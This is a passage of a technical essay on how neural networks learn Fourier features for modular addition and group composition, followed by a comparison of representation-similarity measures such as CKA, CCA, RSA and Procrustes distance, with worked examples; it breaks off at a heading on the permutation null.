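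(2/p³) Σ |X(k)|² X(k) U(k) V(k) W(k)*,

where U, V and W are the transforms of the three weight vectors, the star denotes the complex conjugate, and the sum runs over the nonzero frequencies. No term mixes two frequencies. The template's coefficient enters each term three times, once for each encoded input and once for the encoded target.

Let n be the length of all the unit's weights taken together. The direction of the weights changes at a rate proportional to n and their length at a rate proportional to n², so while n is small the direction settles first. The paper's first theorem identifies the best direction. Utility is highest when u, v and w are all pure cosines at the frequency ξ where |X(k)| is largest, and their phases satisfy

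s_u + s_v = s_w + s_x (up to full turns),

where s_x is the phase of the template's own wave. This is the phase relation that made the useful term survive in the squared sum above. The highest utility is √(2/27)·|X(ξ)|³/p^(3/2).

Next comes growth. If q is the utility of the unit's direction and η the learning rate, then dn/dt = 3ηqn². A unit that starts at a small length n₀ therefore needs a time of about 1/(3ηqn₀) to reach length 1, where it begins to affect the output. Putting in the highest possible q gives a lower bound on the wait:

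√(3/2) · p^(3/2) / (η n₀ |X(ξ)|³).

In the lower bound on the time until the first unit becomes active, n₀ is the length of the largest dormant unit. The actual time is longer than the bound because units also need time to line up. Halving a coefficient multiplies the bound by eight.

Once units at frequency ξ are active, they quickly fit that wave. By the second theorem, units restricted to ξ can lower the loss by at most |X(ξ)|²/p, and six of them are enough to reach this bound. The dormant units' utility on the remaining error then follows the same formula as before, with ξ and its mirror image p − ξ removed. The process repeats with the next largest coefficient.

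The first theorem's further claim that utility has no other local maxima cannot be right. If a unit aligned with a weaker frequency shifts a small amount ε of its weight onto the strongest one, it loses utility in proportion to ε² and gains only in proportion to ε³. The weaker frequency is therefore also a local maximum, and some units will settle there from the beginning.

A simplified calculation suggests which frequencies the network learns. Let X(k) be the encoding's Fourier coefficient at frequency k, and suppose a unit's three weight vectors have equal strength c at that frequency, with their phases already aligned. Then c grows at a rate proportional to |X(k)|³c², and the frequency with the largest product of |X(k)|³ and starting strength comes to dominate the unit. A frequency with half the coefficient of another must start more than eight times as strong to dominate. With enough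 units, some will align with the frequency that has the largest coefficient, and these will grow fastest, so the predicted ordering by coefficient size should hold as long as the coefficients are well separated.

### Three frequencies with p = 20

The published experiment uses a template with X(1) = 10, X(3) = 5 and X(5) = 2.5, and nothing at other frequencies apart from the mirror images. As a list of numbers, the template is

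x[c] = cos(2πc/20) + ½cos(6πc/20) + ¼cos(10πc/20).

The predicted loss at each stage is the sum of the squared coefficients that the network has not yet learned, divided by 20. At the start this is (100 + 25 + 6.25)/20 = 6.5625.

| Frequencies learned | Predicted loss | Next frequency | Bound on the wait, for equal n₀ |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 6.5625 | 1 | 1 unit of time |
| 1 | 1.5625 | 3 | 8 |
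| 1 and 3 | 0.3125 | 5 | 64 |
| 1, 3 and 5 | 0 | none | none |

The network had 18 hidden units, six for each wave. Under gradient descent, its output gained power at frequency 1, then 3, then 5, closely following a numerical simulation of the theory. At the end of training, each unit had a single dominant frequency, and units that shared a frequency had spread-out phases.

Swapping the coefficients of frequencies 1 and 5 should reverse the order. The network would then learn the wave with period 4 first, so for a while its output would depend only on (a + b) mod 4. Examining the two networks after the first drop in loss would reveal different features, even though the architecture and the arithmetic were the same.

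The analysis covers only two-layer networks with a quadratic activation and very small starting weights, and it assumes that all the units needed for a frequency become active together. The network trains on every pair, so no unseen pairs are left for testing. The paper also notes that real loss curves do not always fall in visible steps.

A restriction that matters more for questions about input encoding is that the target uses the same template as the inputs, so changing the template also changes what the network has to output. A frequency with a large coefficient is stronger in the input, and errors on it also add more to the loss. The utility formula suggests how much each effect contributes. With template inputs and one-hot targets, the target's factor would be 1 at every frequency, so |X(k)|² would replace |X(k)|³. The network should then learn the frequencies in the same order, but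 the wait for each would be proportional to 1/|X(k)|².

### One-hot inputs and the starting weights

A one-hot template has |X(k)| = 1 at every frequency, so it does not rank the frequencies. For prime p, a more general argument holds for any activation and does not require small starting weights. Renaming every residue a as ca, for some fixed nonzero c, preserves addition, since ca + cb = c(a + b), but a suitable c can turn a wave of any nonzero frequency into a wave of any other. Renaming one-hot tokens does not change the distribution of trained fully connected networks, so all nonzero frequencies are equally likely to be learned. The random starting weights determine which frequencies each training run learns.

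*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the choice of frequency as a lottery within each hidden unit. Every unit starts with some weight at every frequency, and the frequencies compete. The winning frequency has a large starting magnitude and input and output phases that start close to alignment. This agrees with the simplified calculation above when all the coefficients are equal.

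The main experiment trained 512 ReLU units on all pairs with p = 23, using AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay (a steady shrinking of the weights). Every unit ended with one frequency, and together the units covered all eleven. Both inputs passed through the same weights, so s = t in the squared sum above, and the output phase was twice the input phase. With those phases, the terms in 2A and 2B no longer cancel. In the idealised version with quadratic units, the right answer still scores highest, and the wrong answers 2a and 2b score half as far above the background.

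When a network is wide enough to cover every frequency, the random seed determines which unit learns which frequency, but two runs learn nearly the same set. In a network that keeps only a few frequencies, two runs may have none in common, so a list of the frequencies one model uses would reflect its random seed.

### From cycles to other groups

Residues under addition form a group, a set of operations that can be combined and undone. The 120 ways to rearrange five objects form another, called S5, in which the order of two rearrangements usually matters. An irreducible representation, or irrep, assigns a square matrix to each element so that combining elements corresponds to multiplying their matrices, and no change of coordinates splits all the matrices into smaller independent blocks. ("Representation" here does not refer to a network's activations.) For residues, the irreps correspond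 to the frequencies. In real numbers, frequency k assigns residue a the 2 × 2 matrix that rotates the plane by ωa. For S5, the trivial irrep assigns 1 to every rearrangement, and the sign irrep assigns +1 or −1 depending on whether the rearrangement takes an even or odd number of swaps. The others are two irreps of 4 × 4 matrices, two of 5 × 5 and one of 6 × 6.

Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Group Composition*, extend the template result to any finite group and to sequences of m elements. The template is now a list with one number for each group element, and its Fourier coefficient at an irrep ρ is a matrix X(ρ). Each neuron's utility is highest when its weights lie in a single irrep, namely the one with the largest value of

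‖X(ρ)‖^(m+1) / (Cd)^((m−1)/2).

Here ‖X(ρ)‖ is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector, d is the size of the irrep's matrices, and C is 1 if the irrep is equivalent to its own complex conjugate and 2 otherwise. After learning one irrep, the network learns the one with the next largest value. With two residues as input, m + 1 = 3, which gives the cube again.

For one-hot inputs, every irrep has ‖X(ρ)‖ = 1, so the formula gives higher scores to irreps with smaller matrices. For sequences of two elements of S5, the sign irrep scores 1 and a 4 × 4 irrep scores ½. With five elements, the scores are 1 and 1/16. The preference is weak for pairs and grows with sequence length. Like the original result, the theorem applies when the starting weights are very small and the targets are encoded in the same way as the inputs.

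Sequence length also affects how large the network must be. Marchetti and colleagues show that a two-layer network can add m residues modulo p exactly with (m + 1)·2^(m−1)·⌊p/2⌋ hidden units, where the brackets mean rounding down. With p = 10, that is 30 units for two residues and 480 for five. A recurrent network can reuse the same units at every step, so its width need not grow with m. They prove that such a solution exists, but not that gradient descent finds it. In one experiment on a group built from two cycles, recurrent networks did learn irreps one at a time.

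Before these theorems, Chughtai and colleagues had trained 50 networks on pairs from S5, using one-hot inputs and different random seeds. Each network had one hidden layer of ReLUs and was trained with weight decay on only part of the multiplication table. In the network they examined most closely, the sign irrep and one of the 4 × 4 irreps accounted for all of both embedding tables, which had rank 17 (1 + 16) out of a possible 120. Removing the 4 × 4 component from the hidden layer raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than guessing.

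The other seeds used the same algorithm with different irreps. Most networks learned two, but some learned more. The sign irrep and the first of the 4 × 4 irreps were the most common. The other 4 × 4 irrep and the 5 × 5 ones appeared less often, and the 6 × 6 one never appeared. Chughtai and colleagues also tested six other groups with four seeds each, and again the algorithm stayed the same while the irreps changed. They conclude that interpreting one network is not enough to understand how others behave on the same task.

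The networks consistently learned the sign irrep early, as the formula predicts, but they did not learn the other irreps strictly in order of size. The formula also gives the two 4 × 4 irreps of S5 the same score, so it cannot explain why the networks learned one of them more often. These networks differ from the ones the theory assumes in activation, starting weights and training data, and any of those differences could explain the mismatches.

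In a second set of proofs, the initialization matters more. In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove that, for pairs of one-hot inputs, the weights of every hidden unit converge with probability one to a single nontrivial irrep (together with its complex conjugate). They also prove that each nontrivial irrep is equally likely when the group is commutative, as with residues under addition. There is no such theorem for other groups, but in an experiment on the 24 rearrangements of four objects, more units converged to the larger irreps than to the smaller ones.

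Although this looks like the opposite of the preference for small irreps that Marchetti and colleagues describe, He and colleagues agree that a small irrep offers higher utility. But a random weight vector starts with more of its length in the large irreps, because an irrep of size d takes up d² dimensions. For permutations of four objects, a 3 × 3 irrep takes up 9 of the 24 dimensions and the sign irrep takes up one. Most units therefore start closer to a large irrep and stay there because each irrep is a local maximum.

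The two papers also measure different things. Marchetti and colleagues predict which irrep the network learns first, while He and colleagues count how many units learn each irrep by the end of training. In the second analysis, each unit's weight vectors change direction but keep a fixed length, so units can't outgrow one another. A network could learn the sign irrep first with a few units and still end up with most of its units on larger irreps.

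### Inputs that are already waves

In the experiment with 39 target functions from *Algebraic Representability as the Limiting Regime of Grokking*, the fixed encoding of residue a was the complex number ω^a, with ω now standing for e^(2πi/p). This hands the network one frequency and withholds the rest. The activation function raises its input to a fixed power k, so each hidden unit computes

(W₁ω^a + W₂ω^b)^k,

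and expanding the bracket gives only the k + 1 waves ω^(la + (k−l)b), for l from 0 to k. Extra units change the mixture but never add a wave. A target of the form ma + nb, with m and n small and not negative, is therefore within reach only if m + n = k. Squaring allows a + b, 2a and 2b but not a + 2b. Subtraction is the same as a + (p − 1)b, so with p = 97 it would need an activation of degree 97.

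This prediction matched 584 of 585 training runs, and the one exception succeeded with longer training. Depending on the degree, the network could learn three to seven of the 39 targets, and it did not even fit the training data for the rest.

A trainable table of complex numbers for each input removed this boundary. Squaring can now solve a² + b², for example, by learning the entries ω^(a²) and ω^(b²) and multiplying them. But the p × p matrix of outputs for all input pairs still has rank at most k + 1, whatever the embeddings. The matrices for all the linear targets, and for a² + b, a + b² and a² + b², have rank 1, while the matrix for ab has rank 97, which is why only ab remained unsolved at every degree tested.

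The sharp boundary thus came from the encoding, and only the failure on ab came from the network. The trainable tables slowed learning, since the network first had to find suitable angles. It took about 3,800 steps to solve 90% of the solvable cases at degree 2, and 7,900 at degree 6. An ordinary ReLU network with one-hot inputs fitted the training data for all 39 targets, including ab. On the harder targets it showed grokking, a long delay between fitting the training pairs and answering unseen pairs correctly. The delay was between 3,700 and 7,500 steps.

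Supplying more waves may not help if the network cannot adjust them. In *Structured Features Overfit Where Random Features Grok*, Kam, Bessafi and Cadet (2026) encoded each pair (a, b) as a fixed list of waves ω^(ra + sb), with r and s running from −M to M, and trained only a linear readout. The target was a − b modulo 97, which corresponds to a single wave on the list. There were 3,763 training pairs, and guessing would be right about 1% of the time.

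| Waves on the list | Best accuracy on unseen pairs |
|---|---|
| 1,369 | 99.9% |
| 2,401 | 91.2% |
| 3,249 | 50.6% |
| 4,225 | 18.5% |
| 6,561 | 6.6% |

All the waves have the same amplitude, so the encoding does not favor the one the target needs. With a limited sample, the other waves partly overlap with it, and the readout spreads its weights over them. By contrast, Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026) prove that a linear readout on random features groks, with a delay that grows as weight decay gets weaker.

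This comparison is less direct than the title suggests. Kam and colleagues did not train on random features under the same conditions, and they used a single strength of weight decay, which affects accuracy. With 2,401 waves and almost no penalty on the weights, solving exactly for the readout gave 100% accuracy on unseen pairs, compared with 91% in the table. Kam and colleagues expect grokking to return as weight decay approaches zero. They also set all but 1,089 of the 4,225 waves to zero, and accuracy returned to 100%. A feature that is always zero is equivalent to a missing one, so this test repeats the result for short lists and does not isolate a separate cause.

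### The order in which the analyst lists the residues

The usual order of the residues works for Fourier analysis of modular addition, but multiplication needs a different order. For any prime p, the powers of some number g run through all the nonzero residues. The exponent that produces a residue is its discrete logarithm. Multiplying two nonzero residues adds their discrete logarithms modulo p − 1, so multiplication becomes modular addition when the residues are ordered by discrete logarithm.

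For p = 7 and g = 3, the powers of g modulo p are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5. Suppose a hidden unit's weights alternate between +1 and −1 along that sequence, forming a pure wave of period 2. In the usual order from 0 to 6, with a weight of 0 for residue 0, the weights are 0, +1, +1, −1, +1, −1, −1. Their Fourier power in this order is 7 at every nonzero frequency, so a clean feature for multiplication has the same flat spectrum at those frequencies as a one-hot vector. The same is true for every prime and every nonconstant wave in the exponents.

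Xu (2026), in *Spectral Edge Dynamics Reveal Functional Modes of Learning*, observed this effect in two-layer transformers trained with p = 97. Xu analyzed the attention weights rather than the embeddings, nudging the weights along each of the main directions in which they were moving during training and recording how strongly the internal activations changed for every input pair. Xu then averaged the changes over pairs with the same answer, listed the averages in a chosen order, and calculated the share of Fourier power at the strongest frequency.

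For multiplication, the leading direction's share was 0.054 in the usual order and 0.32 in the order of discrete logarithms (with g = 5), where the top three directions all peaked at the same frequency. For addition, the top three directions peaked at frequency 25 or 26 in the usual order, with shares of up to 0.40, but switching to the logarithmic order cut those shares to between a fifth and a third of their size.

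Xu compares these shares with 0.021, the value for a completely even spectrum. That baseline is too low, because the measure always picks the strongest of 48 frequencies, and in pure noise the strongest would have a share of about 0.09 on average. Compared with noise, the multiplication result in the usual order is no better, but the result in logarithmic order is still clearly higher. Even in logarithmic order, about two-thirds of the power is at other frequencies, so the pattern is far from a pure wave.

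Re-indexing did not always help. For a² + b², Xu tried five ways of arranging the inputs or answers, and none gave a dominant frequency. For subtraction, the main directions were no more concentrated than the minor ones. A flat spectrum may mean that a network has no periodic structure, or that the analyst has not found the right order. The algebra of modular arithmetic suggests which orders to try, but most tasks have no such guide.

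## Measures of spectrum, geometry and similarity

Unlike several other measures, a Fourier spectrum depends on the order in which the analyst lists the inputs. Each of those other measures is insensitive to some other difference between representations, so two researchers can measure the same activations and reach different conclusions. Some of these measures summarise one representation, and others compare two.

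These measures all start from a table X with one row for each of n inputs and one column for each unit. The usual first step is to centre the table by subtracting each column's mean. From here on, X and Y are centred tables whose rows list the same inputs in the same order, and ‖X‖ is the square root of the sum of X's squared entries.

### Spectrum and effective dimension

The covariance spectrum is the list of eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, … of X^T X/n. There are two common ways to turn it into a single number of dimensions. One is to add up the eigenvalues from the largest down and count how many it takes to reach 90% of the total. This is the number of principal components for 90% of the variance. The other is the participation ratio,

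PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

If D eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the participation ratio is D. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a soft count of the nonzero eigenvalues. Adding a tiny eigenvalue raises the rank of the matrix by one but barely changes the participation ratio. The paper also cites a finding that if the ratio is, say, 10, the top 10 directions typically hold 70–80% of the variance.

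The table shows both measures for the values 0 to 3, each equally frequent, before any training. In the last row, the first bit is three times as large as before.

| Encoding | Covariance spectrum | Components for 90% | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two bits | 1, 1 | 2 | 2 |
| One-hot | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Two bits, first one tripled | 9, 1 | 1 | 100/82 ≈ 1.22 |

The stretched bits still carry two bits of information, but both measures now give a dimension close to one. The component count is sensitive to its threshold. With a stretch of 2.9 instead of 3, the first component would hold 89.4% of the variance and the count would be 2, while the participation ratio would barely change, to 1.23.

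A third option is the effective rank, which is the exponential of the entropy of the eigenvalues' shares of their sum. It is 1.38 for the stretched bits. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) notes that a long tail of small eigenvalues affects the effective rank more than the participation ratio, so the two can differ in size even when they agree on the trend.

Centring also affects the participation ratio. Writing the bits as 0 and 1 instead of −1 and +1 shifts the points but leaves the centred ratio at 2. Without centring, the ratio would fall to 1.6.

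### Equal spectra with different uses

A covariance spectrum does not depend on which input produced which activations, so shuffling the rows of X leaves it unchanged.

*Compositional Objectives* (Vivekananda, Bettadapura and Subramanian, 2026) gives an example of two representations with the same spectrum, only one of which is useful for the task. Each input consists of three independent random signs t, a and b, and the task is to report t. The first representation is (t, a)/√2 and the second is (a, b)/√2. Both have a covariance matrix with 1/2 in each diagonal entry and 0 elsewhere, so their spectra are identical and both participation ratios are 2. The sign of the first representation's first coordinate is always t. The second representation contains no information about t, so no classifier can do better than chance with it.

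A flatter spectrum can still accompany better performance in practice. Vivekananda and colleagues trained three image models, each with a different objective, and the one with the flattest spectrum (an effective rank of 175 out of 192) was the most accurate on six of seven classification tests. On two tests of spatial relations, however, all three models scored within 0.6 percentage points of one another. The training runs also differed in image preprocessing, so the spectrum may not explain the differences in accuracy.

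### Representational similarity analysis

To compare two representations, a researcher has to deal with the fact that their units don't correspond. Unit 5 of one network has no particular relation to unit 5 of another. Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which comes from neuroscience, avoids the problem by comparing inputs instead of units. The researcher calculates the distance between every pair of rows of X, does the same for Y, and correlates the two lists of n(n − 1)/2 distances:

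RSA = corr(distances in X, distances in Y).

*Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), a survey of such measures, lists several options for both the distance and the correlation used in RSA. With Euclidean distances, shifting, rotating or uniformly rescaling either representation does not change the score. The original version of RSA defined the similarity of two inputs as the correlation between their activity patterns across units, and rotating a representation can change that correlation.

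The four values have six pairwise distances. With the original bits, four of these are 2 and two are 2.83. Stretching the first bit changes them to 2, 6 and 6.32, each occurring twice. The Pearson correlation between the two lists of distances is 0.56. The Spearman correlation, which uses only ranks, is higher, at 0.87, because the stretch never reverses the order of two distances. Neither correlation is defined when either set of bits is compared with the one-hot vectors, because the one-hot distances are all equal.

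### Canonical correlations

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) looks for a weighted sum of X's units and a weighted sum of Y's units that correlate as strongly as possible across inputs:

ρ₁ = max over w and v of corr(Xw, Yv).

Canonical correlation analysis then finds a second pair of sums, uncorrelated with the first, and so on. In practice, one computes the canonical correlations ρ₁, ρ₂, and so on as the singular values of the matrix of inner products between an orthonormal basis for the columns of X and one for the columns of Y. The usual score is the sum of the correlations, or of their squares, divided by the smaller of the two numbers of dimensions.

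Any invertible linear map of the units leaves the possible weighted sums, and therefore the score, unchanged. Stretching the first bit therefore keeps both canonical correlations at 1. The bits and the one-hot vectors also score 1, because each bit is a weighted sum of the one-hot units. The score is a mean over only two dimensions, so it leaves out the third one-hot dimension, which a linear readout needs to report whether the bits differ.

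Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) prove in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* that invariance to invertible linear maps makes a similarity measure useless for wide layers. If a representation has at least as many dimensions as there are inputs, and the inputs' vectors are linearly independent, an invertible linear map can turn it into any other such representation, so the measure must give them all the same score. With centred tables, n − 1 dimensions are enough for n inputs. An embedding table for the numbers 0 to 999 with a few thousand coordinates per token would normally meet this condition, so CCA would give a perfect score to any two such tables, whatever their geometry.

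*Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) mentions that CCA is also sensitive to small perturbations when a representation has much more variance in some directions than in others. CCA gives directions that hold only noise as much weight as the rest. Singular vector CCA (SVCCA) tries to fix this by keeping only the top principal components of each representation, usually enough to explain 99% of the variance, before running CCA.

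This cut can also remove signal. Suppose one representation stretches the first of two bits tenfold and another stretches the second tenfold. The stretched bit holds 100/101 of the variance, just over 99%, so SVCCA keeps only the first bit of one representation and only the second bit of the other. These bits are uncorrelated, so SVCCA gives a score of 0, while CCA gives 1.

### Linear CKA and Procrustes distance

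Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares Gram matrices. In its linear form, one centres both tables, computes K = XX^T and L = YY^T, multiplies the matching entries of K and L and adds up the products. Dividing by the sizes of both matrices gives a score between 0 and 1:

CKA = Σ K_ij L_ij / (‖K‖ ‖L‖).

CKA is unaffected by shifts, rotations and uniform rescaling, and it is closely related to RSA. Subtracting the row and column means from the full table of squared Euclidean distances, including its diagonal, gives the centred Gram matrix times −2. The two measures can still disagree, as Yamins and Nayebi (2026) explain in *Contravariance Theory*. CKA keeps the complete centred geometry, while RSA also discards the diagonal of the table and the average of the other entries. This leaves RSA with nothing to compare for the one-hot vectors, because the distances between them are all equal.

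For the bits, K has two nonzero eigenvalues, both 4, and its size is √32. For the one-hot vectors, L has three nonzero eigenvalues, all 1, and its size is √3. The two bit patterns are eigenvectors of both matrices, so the sum of products is 4 · 1 + 4 · 1 = 8, and CKA is 8/√96 ≈ 0.82. The matrix for the stretched bits has nonzero eigenvalues of 36 and 4. The CKA between the stretched and original bits is (36 · 4 + 4 · 4)/(√1312 · √32) ≈ 0.78.

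Procrustes distance measures what is left after rotating or reflecting one representation to fit the other as closely as possible:

d = min over orthogonal Q of ‖XQ − Y‖ = √(‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2(s₁ + s₂ + …)),

where the s_i are the singular values of X^T Y. (If one representation has fewer units, columns of zeros make up the difference.) The distance does not change if someone applies a rotation to either representation, but it does change with their overall scale. To remove that dependence, researchers often divide each table by its size first. The distance then depends only on the cosine (s₁ + s₂ + …)/(‖X‖ ‖Y‖), also called the normalized Bures similarity.

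| Score | Bits and one-hot vectors | Bits and stretched bits |
|---|---|---|
| RSA, Euclidean distances, Pearson | undefined | 0.56 |
| RSA, Euclidean distances, Spearman | undefined | 0.87 |
| Mean canonical correlation | 1 | 1 |
| Linear CKA | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Procrustes cosine | 0.82 | 0.89 |

Linear CKA places the original bits closer to the one-hot vectors than to a stretched copy of themselves, whereas the Procrustes cosine gives the reverse order.

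### Why high-variance directions dominate CKA

Kornblith and colleagues rewrite CKA in terms of eigenvectors. Let K have eigenvalues λ_i with eigenvectors u_i, and L have eigenvalues μ_j with eigenvectors v_j. Then

CKA = Σ λ_i μ_j (u_i · v_j)² / (‖K‖ ‖L‖).

The mean squared canonical correlation uses the same sum of (u_i · v_j)² without the eigenvalues, so CKA is a version of CCA that weights each pair of directions by the variance each direction explains in its own representation. If two representations share two directions, and both have nine times as much variance along the first as along the second, the first contributes 81 times as much to the CKA numerator. The factor is nine for the Procrustes cosine, because it sums the s_i, while CKA sums their squares.

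If the second of the stretched bits is deleted, no probe can recover it, yet the CKA between the full and reduced representations is still 0.994. The Procrustes cosine is 0.949. For the same reason, CKA would be largely insensitive to the hard property in Lampinen and colleagues' networks.

In *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024) started with random noise and adjusted it by gradient steps to make it more similar to recordings from monkeys' brains. During this process, they measured how well a linear classifier could read task variables from the adjusted noise. With CKA as the score, the noise captured the second principal component much later than with a Procrustes score. On one dataset, where monkeys had to attend to either colour or motion, CKA came close to 1 while the classifier still performed worse on the adjusted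 noise than on the real recording.

The same experiments give no general threshold for a good score. On another dataset, the score at which the classifier could extract 90% of the task information ranged from below 0.5 to almost 1, depending on the measure. When Cloos and colleagues compared trained recurrent networks with the recordings, which networks scored as most similar to the brain also depended on the measure.

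Yamins and Nayebi prove that a linear CKA of exactly 1 implies a perfect Procrustes fit, up to a single overall rescaling, and that a score close enough to 1 implies a good fit. A CKA of 0.99 guarantees little, however, because the general bound on the misfit shrinks only with the fourth root of the shortfall from 1. Reducing the shortfall from 0.01 to 0.0001 lowers the bound by a factor of only about three. The proof is therefore consistent with the finding of Cloos and colleagues that, on one dataset, high CKA was compatible with much lower Procrustes scores.

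The choice of similarity measure sometimes makes little difference. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025) compared people's brain activity with vision and language models, region by region. CKA and RSA scores correlated at 0.91 across regions, although CKA gave higher scores than RSA in one high-level visual area and lower scores in early visual areas.

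All of these scores also depend on which inputs and units the researcher samples. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026) prove in *Centered Kernel Distance* that neither CKA nor squared Procrustes distance has an unbiased estimator.

### Probe transfer

Another way to compare two representations, X and Y, is to train a probe on X and test it on Y. If training produces weights w and a constant c, the transfer accuracy is the share of inputs i for which the sign of w · y_i + c matches the label, where y_i is row i of Y.

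A probe for the first bit, trained on the original bits, has weights (1, 0) and a constant of 0. It works perfectly on the stretched bits. But if the two bits swap places, the probe uses the wrong one and its accuracy drops to 50%, even though every other measure described here is unaffected by the swap. Direct transfer therefore makes the most sense within one network, for example to test whether it represents an item in the same way under two input encodings. To compare two networks, a researcher first has to align them, for instance by fitting a Procrustes rotation on some inputs, and then test the probe on others.

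Two representations can agree on the one property a probe tests and differ on everything else. Klabunde and colleagues describe a measure called GULP that compares representations over every target function up to a fixed size. For each target, it trains a separate linear regression on each representation, and GULP is the largest gap between the two sets of predictions. Without a penalty on the regression weights, GULP can be calculated from the mean squared canonical correlation. Similarly, Xiong and colleagues cite a proof that the centered kernel distance, an unnormalised relative of CKA, equals the average gap between linearly decoded signals over random tasks. Both the largest gap and the average gap may be poor guides to the gap on the one task a researcher cares about.

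When the task is known, a representation can be compared with the task's labels. In the example with equal spectra, the CKA between the two representations is 0.5, which is not enough to tell which of them contains t. The CKA with t is 0.71 for the first and 0 for the second. Alleman and colleagues similarly correlated the Gram matrices of hidden layers with those of the labels.

### Choosing which differences count

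The table shows whether transforming only one of the two representations can change each comparison score. For measures of a single representation, it shows whether transforming that representation can change the value. The entries for the comparison measures, except probe transfer, follow Klabunde and colleagues and Kornblith and colleagues.

| Measure | Shift | Rotation, or reordering of units | Uniform rescaling | Unequal stretch |
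|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariance spectrum | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Participation ratio, components for 90% | No | No | No | Yes |
| RSA with Euclidean distances | No | No | No | Yes |
| CCA | No | No | No | No |
| SVCCA | No | No | No | Only if it keeps different directions |
| Linear CKA | No | No | No | Yes |
| Procrustes distance | Only without centring | No | Only without dividing by size | Yes |
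| Probe transfer without alignment | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless the constant is 0 | Yes |

The main dispute concerns the last column. Raghu and colleagues, who introduced SVCCA, argue for ignoring all invertible linear maps, because the next layer can undo them without changing the network's output. Kornblith and colleagues reply that gradient descent is sensitive to stretches, though not to rotations, as the calculation with A^T A showed. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) adds the example of batch normalisation, an invertible linear operation that rescales each unit's activity and changes how networks behave.

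Kornblith and colleagues also tested similarity measures by training ten convolutional networks from different random starting weights and checking whether each layer's closest match in another network was the layer at the same depth. Linear CKA found the right layer 99.3% of the time, linear regression 45.4%, SVCCA at most 15.1% and CCA at most 10.6%. In transformers, all the measures did reasonably well, and one version of CCA was among the best, so CKA's advantage depends on the architecture.

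The argument from training justifies ignoring rotations only for plain gradient descent. Adam can learn different solutions from rotated inputs, so researchers who study models trained with it have reason to care about individual units too. Yamins and Nayebi therefore distinguish weak alignment between networks, where a linear map plus a shift turns one network's activations into the other's, from strong alignment, where individual units match apart from rescaling.

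They prove that weak alignment, even when exact, places no lower limit on linear CKA. Take a layer that computes two uncorrelated features of equal variance. Network A has M copies of the unit for the first feature and one unit for the second, and network B has one unit for the first and M copies for the second. Each network divides the outgoing weight of a copied unit equally among the copies, so both networks compute exactly the same function, and an invertible linear map turns one hidden layer into the other. Making M copies of a unit multiplies that feature's contribution to the Gram matrix by M. The eigenvalues are therefore in the ratio M to 1 for A and 1 to M for B, and

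CKA = (M · 1 + 1 · M)/(M² + 1) = 2M/(M² + 1).

This is 0.80 for two copies, 0.20 for ten and 0.02 for a hundred. Canonical correlations stay at 1 throughout. In ReLU networks, rescaling has the same effect without any copies. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by 3 and dividing its outgoing weights by 3 preserves the function but triples the unit's activity.

A hundred copies of one unit is an extreme case, but milder imbalances are plausible. For instance, two networks trained on modular addition can have different numbers of units for each frequency, which lowers the CKA between them even if they use the same frequencies in the same way.

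Yamins and Nayebi propose counting each distinct unit once before calculating CKA, which brings the score in their example back to 1. This correction makes sense for a researcher who wants to know whether two networks compute the same function from the same features. But the copies matter if the networks will be trained further. M copies of a unit act like a single unit stretched by √M, so under gradient descent a new linear readout would learn from the copied feature M times as fast. The two networks would then generally learn different things from the same few new examples, so the low CKA would be a useful warning.

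## Sampling error and the baselines a comparison needs

For the values 0 to 3, the linear CKA between the pairs of bits and the one-hot vectors is 0.82, and shuffling the one-hot vectors among the four values doesn't change it. The one-hot vectors are all equally far apart, so a shuffle leaves their centred Gram matrix unchanged. The score therefore can't depend on which value has which code, even though 0.82 looks like strong agreement. Scores for trained networks can mislead in similar ways. They can be high because the inputs are few or already similar under both encodings, and low because of noise unrelated to the encoding.

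### Why few inputs inflate CKA

If X and Y have n rows each, the average linear CKA over all possible shuffles of Y's rows is exactly

√(PR_X · PR_Y) / (n − 1),

where PR_X and PR_Y are the participation ratios of the two tables. Averaging the centred Gram matrix L over all shuffles leaves the centred identity matrix times tr L/(n − 1), where the trace tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. The sum of matching entries with K is therefore tr K · tr L/(n − 1). Dividing by ‖K‖‖L‖ gives the formula, because tr K/‖K‖ is the square root of the participation ratio. The bits and the one-hot vectors have ratios of 2 and 3, so the average is √6/3 ≈ 0.82.

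The inflation comes from the diagonals of the Gram matrices. Each diagonal entry is an input's inner product with itself, which is never negative, so the diagonals raise the score however the inputs are paired. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* shows that two unrelated tables of random numbers, each with n inputs and P columns, have an expected CKA of about P/(P + n + 1). With 1,024 inputs and 1,024 columns, that is 0.50. Two random embedding tables for the numbers 0 to 999, with 4,096 coordinates per number, have an expected CKA of about 0.80, which rises to 0.98 if only 100 of those numbers are used.

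The inflation is smaller when the variance lies in few directions. If two layers each have a participation ratio of 20 and are compared on 1,000 inputs, their similarity score after shuffling averages only 0.02, however many units they have.

The same paper compared two image classifiers with people's brain responses to 720 pictures, recorded by fMRI. Ordinary CKA was only slightly higher when the pictures were correctly paired than when they were shuffled. With MEG recordings, there was no difference. A debiased version of CKA, which leaves out the diagonals and adjusts the centring, gave roughly zero for shuffled data and a small positive score for correctly paired fMRI data.

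### The permutation null

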